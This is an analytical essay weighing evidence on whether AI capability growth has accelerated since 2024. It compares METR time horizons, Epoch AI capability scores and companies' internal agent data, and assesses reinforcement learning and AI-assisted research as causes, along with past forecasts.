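Epoch AI's public scores for Anthropic's models show the same ambiguity. They rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. If the second period ends with Opus 4.8 instead, the pace is 16 points a year, about 1.3 times as fast as in the first period.

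So each set of data supports a different answer:

| Data | Constant growth rate | Straight segments with a break | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, 2019 to early 2025 | Fits well | Possible, but not needed | Possible, but not needed |
| Time horizon, ECI and mathematics index, up to April 2026 | Predicts worse | Best predictor overall | Some curves predict about as well |
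| WeirdML V2, up to April 2026 | Fits best | No evidence, but little early data | No evidence, but little early data |
| ECI of record-setting reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | Fits well | Not needed | Not needed |
| Anthropic's index since March 2024 | Fits poorly | Fits, with a break around October 2025 or a later jump | Possible |

The simplest account that fits most of this evidence is that the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially in two periods, doubling about every seven months until around 2024 and about every three to four months since then. Proponents of the convergence argument are right that the time horizon has grown exponentially for long stretches, but the rate has not been steady.

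Another year of data may not show whether the acceleration is continuing. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours by November 2027. If the doubling time shrank steadily to 1.8 months over that year, the horizon would reach about 660 hours. Those outcomes differ by a factor of 2.4, much less than the factor of 12 between the lower and upper limits for Opus 4.6.

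## Whether the benchmark trend holds in real work

METR's time horizon measures AI performance on tasks that METR chose, most of which a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That follows only if the trend also holds for the work people are paid to do. AI companies have begun to publish data on how their agents perform in their own research departments.

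### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this data "looks nothing like" the benchmark trend. He converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared these with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. He also compared those task lengths with the projections in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

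| Source of the expected time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's actual horizon | Multiple of Google's actual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |

Naam converts the best ECI score in September into a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 for OpenAI and by 177 for Google gives actual horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

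He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear right answer, so they leave out much of the mess of real work.

OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily despite their 12-minute horizon. The median researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. An agent that often fails can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. But heavy use doesn't show that the work is good, and the researchers still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

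### What OpenAI measured

For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded at requests from the company's researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. METR, by contrast, timed people on most of its tasks and wrote a marking scheme in advance.

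OpenAI also says in its post that it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a short horizon because the intern works under human direction. In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. The Rundown AI reports that agents working without help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

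These four numbers show that agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. At that low level of reliability, the length of task agents could handle more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's logistic formula to the same numbers gives rough horizons for other success rates. The fit treats all tasks in the shorter group as 2.8 hours long and all those in the longer group as 5.7 hours, the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

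| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and it barely grew, as he says. But at 35% success, the horizon grew about as fast as in METR's latest trend, a doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's conclusion about growth therefore depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate.

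The bottom row is also the least reliable, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under 8 months. The same change would barely affect the 50% row.

The 80% horizon is so short because success in this data depends only weakly on task length. OpenAI's October 80% horizon is about an eighth of its 50% horizon, while METR found a ratio between a sixth and a quarter on its own tasks. Success also seems to depend heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the task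 is short, limiting them to short tasks won't guarantee 80% success overall.

Differences this large also mean that the average success rate can change even if the agents don't. If researchers split their requests evenly between those two kinds of work, the average would be 52%. If they learned to send the agents four checks for every coding task, it would rise to 68%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement. Changes in the requests could also have hidden some improvement, since OpenAI wrote in its September post that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level work, and the hardest requests within each group may have become harder.

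### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, which is a good objection to his larger ratios. METR's best result in November was 27 hours at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so the equivalent result would be 4.5 to 7 hours, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam compares with the companies' 80% horizons.

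His smaller ratios are much better supported. Even without the ECI, a range of 4.5 to 7 hours is 22 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 30 to 47 times Google's 9 minutes.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's data with the score of the matching model. It would matter for the best AI available anywhere, but it would have to be enormous, because a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's current pace.

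Anthropic instead reports the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the normal pace of progress. Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The companies may really differ this much, but Anthropic has not published success rates by task length that can be compared directly with OpenAI's.

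The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there or to implement an idea that can't work. Benchmark designers can remove such tasks, but a company that studies real requests will count some of them as failures by the agent.

Even a few impossible tasks greatly reduce an agent's measured 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks it is given are impossible, it must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured 80% horizon falls to about 4 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 42 minutes.

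This could explain a good part of Naam's gap, but not slower growth. If the share of impossible requests stays the same, the measured horizon is a constant fraction of the true one, and both double at the same pace. Measured growth would slow only if that share rose over time, perhaps because researchers ask for more as agents improve.

### Tasks without a quick answer

Much of the work that benchmarks leave out has no answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI warned in April that AI progress on such tasks might not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these tasks because it may take a year, for example, to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

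METR's November update included work of this kind. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. They also scored philosophical arguments and, Newsroom America reports, did worse than people.

These results show that the models are weaker at judgment than at coding. They provide less evidence about growth, because a model's designs can improve a lot without any of them reaching "useful".

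Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely the models' scores match the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years and, if the trend since 2023 continues, would match human experts in the first half of 2028.

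He also cites a benchmark from the company Harvey that tests models on realistic legal assignments. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. METR's result for AI-designed evaluations could change as quickly, but it may not.

Todd's evidence is better for some skills than for others. To test "research taste", he uses a benchmark in which models design experiments to improve a result, such as a model's performance after extra training, with as little compute as possible. A computer can measure that result, so the benchmark tests only the part of research taste that is easy to check. Scoring other people's arguments is also easier to test than coming up with new ones. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

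Todd also reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and that books with more than a quarter of their text generated by AI bring in about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. Spending can also rise because more customers try a product, so these figures are weaker evidence than the legal benchmark of how fast the models are improving.

### A lower level or slower growth

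Naam is right that AI performs far worse in real work than a simple reading of METR's chart suggests. Performance in real work could still be growing at the same exponential rate from a lower level, or it could be growing more slowly. If the rate is the same, the two trends would be parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, and a 33-fold gap would be a fixed delay of about 18 months, which is close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. If growth in real work is slower, the delay would get longer every year.

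The legal benchmark results support fast growth from a low starting point, as do OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents complete about a third of the time. At 50% success the evidence is mixed, because a doubling time of 5 months is fast but the gap to METR's trend would still nearly double each year. The main evidence for much slower growth is the 80% horizon. Many employers need at least that much reliability, so slow growth in this horizon could limit the use of AI even while agents complete longer and longer tasks half the time.

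Companies could separate the two readings by keeping a fixed sample of old requests, removing the impossible ones, and running each new model on the rest with the same grader. That would stop changes in what people delegate from affecting the trend. They would also need to publish results for short tasks, so that nobody has to extrapolate the 80% horizon from long ones.

The answer should become clear fairly soon, because the two readings lead to very different forecasts. If OpenAI's 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to nearly three hours by October 2027, but if it doubled every 19 months, it would reach only about 25 minutes.

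## Why progress sped up after 2024

The line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards only if an input that was growing at a constant rate starts growing faster, or if something new is added to the inputs. The two main causes researchers have proposed for the bend since 2024 are that developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning to build reasoning models and that AI systems began to speed up AI research.

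### Slower growth in compute, faster growth in capability

Growth in training compute does not seem to explain the speedup, since public estimates show that growth slowing. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. (Epoch AI's own summary still lists Grok 4 as the highest, at about 5 × 10^26.) GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4, and the record grew 1.9-fold in that time, or 1.7-fold a year. At the earlier pace of 5-fold a year, it would have grown 6.5-fold.

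Capability rose quickly over nearly the same period. GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, has an ECI of 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year. At the earlier rate for reasoning models, 14 points a year, the score would have reached only about 168 by then.

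In Ho and colleagues' formula for capability, with their estimate of k, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year, and better software adds 0.30. Compute growth of only 1.7 times a year would add 0.09, so total progress should have slowed by about a third instead of speeding up.

However, about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic made the model with the record ECI, but the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A much larger training run could therefore have gone unrecorded.

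Two other sources make it unlikely that a hidden surge in compute explains the acceleration. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found no surge in the supply of chips since 2024. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute could still have grown quickly without that growth speeding up.

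### Why reinforcement learning could give a temporary boost

A big change in how developers use training compute may not show up in the total. Before reasoning models, they used nearly all of it for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning used very little, so developers could increase that amount many times over without adding much to the total.

Suppose pretraining takes 1,000 units of compute and reinforcement learning starts with 1. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves the model by the same amount, roughly as OpenAI's chart for o1 suggested.

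| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | |
| 10 | 1,010 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 450% |

The first three steps together only double the total. The fourth costs more than all the earlier ones combined, but improves the models no more than any one of them does. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole training budget. The models keep their gains, but progress slows towards its old pace.

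Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, to more than any company could pay.

Reasoning models fit the timing of the 2024 acceleration well, since Epoch AI's faster trend line begins with the first of them. But Epoch AI at first dated the faster trend to early 2024, several months before anyone could use a reasoning model. If that date is right, something else must have started the acceleration. The date is uncertain, though, because GPT-4's long lead makes it hard to estimate the ECI's slope before the break.

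More reinforcement learning did not produce sudden leaps, either. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that it could raise the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours, and he saw no very large jumps that year, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

The early-2026 forum post used this explanation to forecast that time-horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then make up a sizeable share of training compute. Its best guess was that the old seven-month doubling time would fully return in 2027. It also said growth could instead speed up if models became good enough to accelerate research inside AI companies.

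So far the slowdown has not appeared in METR's November estimate or on the ECI, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the earlier trend. The ECI record barely moved for four months, from late April to September, but this pause did not turn into a slowdown. The forecast runs through 2027, so it could still come true. But dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If so, the boost should be fading by now, and something else must be making up for it.

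### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most likely cause is AI itself. METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, mostly to analyse data.

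METR's access was unusually good but limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to unreleased models. But it did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which matters because a model can help build its successor long before customers see it.

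METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's AECI scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave speed-ups ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A simpler possibility is that the industry as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did.

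The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up that METR attributes to AI therefore comes from people working with AI.

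Readers can't check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible motive. But outsiders would need the missing estimates to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

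There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Its conclusion also went against what some people close to it expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed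 the company's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than the doubling suggests. She measures progress in effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better software.

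At the growth rates given earlier, compute doubles 2.3 times a year (fivefold growth) and software efficiency doubles 3.3 times (tenfold growth, Anson Ho's best guess), for a total of 5.6 doublings. To double that total without faster growth in compute, software has to provide about 9 doublings a year, 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra gets a similar multiple, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

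Finding better software takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so that

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times.

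This calculation depends heavily on the square root. Douglas and Verstyuk used an exponent of 0.8 for research labour instead of 0.5, which means a 2.7-fold rise in output takes only 3.5 times the labour. But their exponent describes research organisations in general, and may not fit AI companies, which spend unusually large amounts on compute.

The staff estimates are also weaker independent support than they seem, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers thought Mythos made them 4 times as productive. Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6 times, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If staff still exaggerate in the same proportion, a reported 12-fold gain means a true gain of about 5-fold. That is near the bottom of Cotra's range, but it would still be a threefold rise from 1.6-fold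 in about half a year.

### Davidson's three links

A large gain in labour doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought splits the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings show about each.

| Link | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
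| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

He revised the top row most because research labour seems to have grown enormously while AECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. In the middle row, compute could hold everything back because researchers need it to test their ideas. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the doubling doesn't count against that. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

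Sceptics of Davidson's account who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour still have to explain why progress doubled. Unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster, the same research effort must have become more productive, which strengthens the third link instead. Davidson regards these points as evidence, though not overwhelming evidence, that progress is accelerating.

### Other lines through the same chart

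Critics accept most of METR's data points but fit different trends to them. The simplest alternative is that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, since it cost about 5 times as much to use as the previous model and was therefore probably about 5 times as large. A company can't repeat an increase like that every few months.

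Mowshowitz replies that a one-off step fits only if the chart leaves out unreleased models. Adding the newest ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, because they continue the steeper line after Mythos.

dprkay's chart, which combines a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope, is a compromise. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raises it from 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one. Either way, progress accelerated by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay also notes that 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report brought up hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

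The most serious challenge comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024. It attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the rest and so set the industry's trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. If AI research tools had added a new acceleration on top of the old one, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar amount. METR may therefore have measured the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

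METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute between different kinds of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders have to choose between METR's judgement, which is based on evidence they can't see, and a simple pattern in noisy public data.

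### Two accelerations with different causes

AI can't have sped up research before it was useful to researchers, so knowing when it became useful helps settle part of the dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's software stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the timing of the increase is more reliable than its size.

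Willison (2026), a programmer outside Anthropic, gives a similar date in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. He had not used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as his everyday tool because he had to correct it too often. That changed in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model with which the agent usually got his coding problems right.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | First reasoning models |
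| February 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Code |
| October 2025 | Start of the faster period in METR's assessment |
| November 2025 | Coding agents become reliable, by Willison's account |
| February to August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rises from under 1% to 26% |

AI research tools can't explain the 2024 acceleration, because it came more than a year before coding agents worked reliably and while Anthropic's engineers were still merging code at the old rate. Reinforcement learning is the best explanation.

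Anthropic's acceleration also began too early for AI tools to explain it easily. METR dates its start to October 2025, slightly before Willison's turning point. Because models take time to train, the benefits of a better research tool should appear months after researchers get it. Anthropic's staff use new models before the public does, but that probably explains only part of the gap. In the spring of 2026, Todd still thought that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, too little to account for Mythos. Something other than AI probably started the acceleration, as METR also believes, and a late expansion of reinforcement learning would fit.

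By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing far more of the work, and the staff's estimates of their own productivity had tripled since the spring. AI probably contributes a good deal to Anthropic's current pace, though the public evidence isn't enough to confirm that it contributes 80%. A boost from reinforcement learning should fade as reinforcement learning's share of compute stops growing, while help from AI should increase with each new model. If Anthropic's line stays steep or steepens through 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will be much harder to defend.

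### A loop that still needs more compute

Even if AI now speeds up research, progress could slow once compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for growth that speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Its test uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

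In the paper's basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of research in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. The total effect is

total = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research)

As a hypothetical example, the direct effect might be 0.5 if ideas get harder to find. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.5%, the loop through AI adds 0.3, for a total of 0.8. With a total below 1, the growth rate falls over time unless companies keep adding people or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, the loop would add 0.6 and the total would be 1.1, enough for growth to accelerate without more people or chips. At exactly 1, growth would be a steady exponential, which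 the paper calls a "knife-edge".

Using real data, the paper estimates that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra ECI point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Over 14 points, a year's progress on the earlier trend, 9% a point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in productivity, short of the sevenfold rise needed for that acceleration.

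The paper came out in September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, but Cotra's larger figure wouldn't change the answer much. If the whole tenfold gain in labour had come since October 2025, when the ECI record was about 150, it would average about 10% a point over the 24 points to Claude Fable 5.2. This check is crude because it treats Anthropic's researchers as typical and averages over a year in which AI's help grew quickly. According to the paper, the gain per point has been rising, and its results don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

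The loop can also weaken. If AI writes code a hundred times faster but each idea still needs a month on thousands of chips, faster coding soon stops helping. Past software progress also depended on growing compute, partly because some improvements work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this dependence on scale to weaken the loop only slightly, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress. Income from AI helps offset these limits by paying for more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build.

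The claim that the inputs speed each other up therefore has more support than when Suleyman made it in April 2026, but the evidence covers a short period and comes mainly from one company. The 2024 acceleration is better explained by a new trend joining the old ones, much as larger budgets did after 2012. AI now seems to speed up software research, but growth in the supply of chips has not sped up. If the inputs do reinforce one another, the doubling time will stay constant only by coincidence, so supporters of the convergence argument can't also forecast progress by extrapolating the old exponential.

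## Past forecasts from these trends, and the limits ahead

People have been extrapolating these trends since at least 2018, so some of their forecasts can now be checked. Sceptics expected growth to run out of money, chips or data within a few years, while others expected it to continue at the same rate. Both groups have made large mistakes.

### Two responses to OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this growth. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that a given amount of computing got ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. At these rates, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

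Carey assumed that a private company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 orders of magnitude more, so the trend could last another 3.7 to 4.6 years. If the US government spent 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project, the trend could last 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper could add another 3 or 4 years.

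Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before the money ran out. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 4 to 5 times a year, and the tenfold rate came partly from an overestimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a worse forecast than Carey when he told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

Carey's $20 billion experiment would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and the 2018 trend would have reached that amount in early 2022. The largest estimate for any model so far is slightly lower and came more than four years later, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

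His spending limit has proved less accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That figure covers all of OpenAI's work rather than a single experiment, but OpenAI was a small research laboratory when Carey wrote. He based his limit on the research budgets of 2017, and AI companies have since found customers and investors who pay for much more.

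Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. AI's abilities in 2018 were already known, so if reaching them had taken far more compute than people realised, each increase in compute had achieved less than they thought. Faster growth would also be harder to sustain. He therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level. He noted that people in other fields usually treat rapidly growing inputs as bad news. For example, spending on drug development has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady.

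Garfinkel's reasoning is sound, but it also implies that each doubling of compute achieved more if compute grew less than the 2018 data showed. With Epoch AI's revised figure for AlphaGo Zero, compute grew about 1,400-fold after AlexNet instead of 300,000-fold. That is 10 doublings rather than 18, so each one achieved about 1.7 times as much. The slowdown he expected also didn't happen. Compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and time horizons grew exponentially before their growth sped up.

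### A 2023 case that the limits were close

Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, compared AI to bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish. He expected AI to run into limits on chips, algorithms and data "quite soon". He guessed that OpenAI already trained its models on 10% of the internet and books. He argued that the other 90% would improve them only a little, because models need exponentially more data for each equal gain in performance. After that, AI would have to produce new knowledge, which takes slow real-world experiments. He thought AI would probably level off at the ability of a very intelligent person who remembered everything humans know.

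He also argued that the burden of proof lies with those who predict exponential growth, because one constraint is enough to stop it. But nearly everyone in the debate agrees that growth will stop eventually, and the petri dish example doesn't show at what level. Thomas Larsen, who commented on the essay, also expected an S-curve but thought it would level off far above human ability.

Larsen also objected to the data argument. He said that scaling laws describe particular algorithms, and that people learn from far less text than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. Hartmann agreed that algorithms were the weakest part of his case, but suggested that evolution might have done much of the brain's training in advance.

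Fresh text has become scarcer since then, much as Hartmann expected, but progress has not slowed. On METR's January 2026 tasks, the best GPT-4 model of late 2023 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks, roughly 450 times as long.

Hartmann had explained why AI could teach itself Go and chess but not most other things. A simulated game is identical to the real one, while a simulated world leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Programming and mathematics turned out to be more like Go, because a computer can check answers the same way in training as in use.

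His argument about experiments in the physical world may still hold, since METR's tasks don't test it. He was also arguing mainly against a sudden takeoff driven by AI improving itself, which has not happened.

### Forecasts that the trend would continue

Starting from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, METR's seven-month doubling time gave a forecast of only about 7 hours for November 2026, 20 months later.

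A doubling time of four months, which Ho and colleagues' capability scale implies, gives

1 hour × 2^(20/4) = 32 hours

Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours, which is much closer to the second figure and implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months over the whole period.

The exact number is uncertain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could make horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If the new horizons are too high by that much, the true figure is about 12 hours, still well above 7. The data are therefore strong evidence against the seven-month forecast, but they can't distinguish between 27 hours and 32.

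When Cotra made her forecasts on 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster growth, with a median forecast of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

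METR's November figure is close to her original median. METR changed the tasks in the meantime, so this doesn't prove she was right the first time. But the estimate that changed her mind had a very wide confidence interval, and she said she didn't take the specific number literally.

The scenario *AI 2027* has looked both too fast and too slow. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) shared METR's results for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter replied that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach that.

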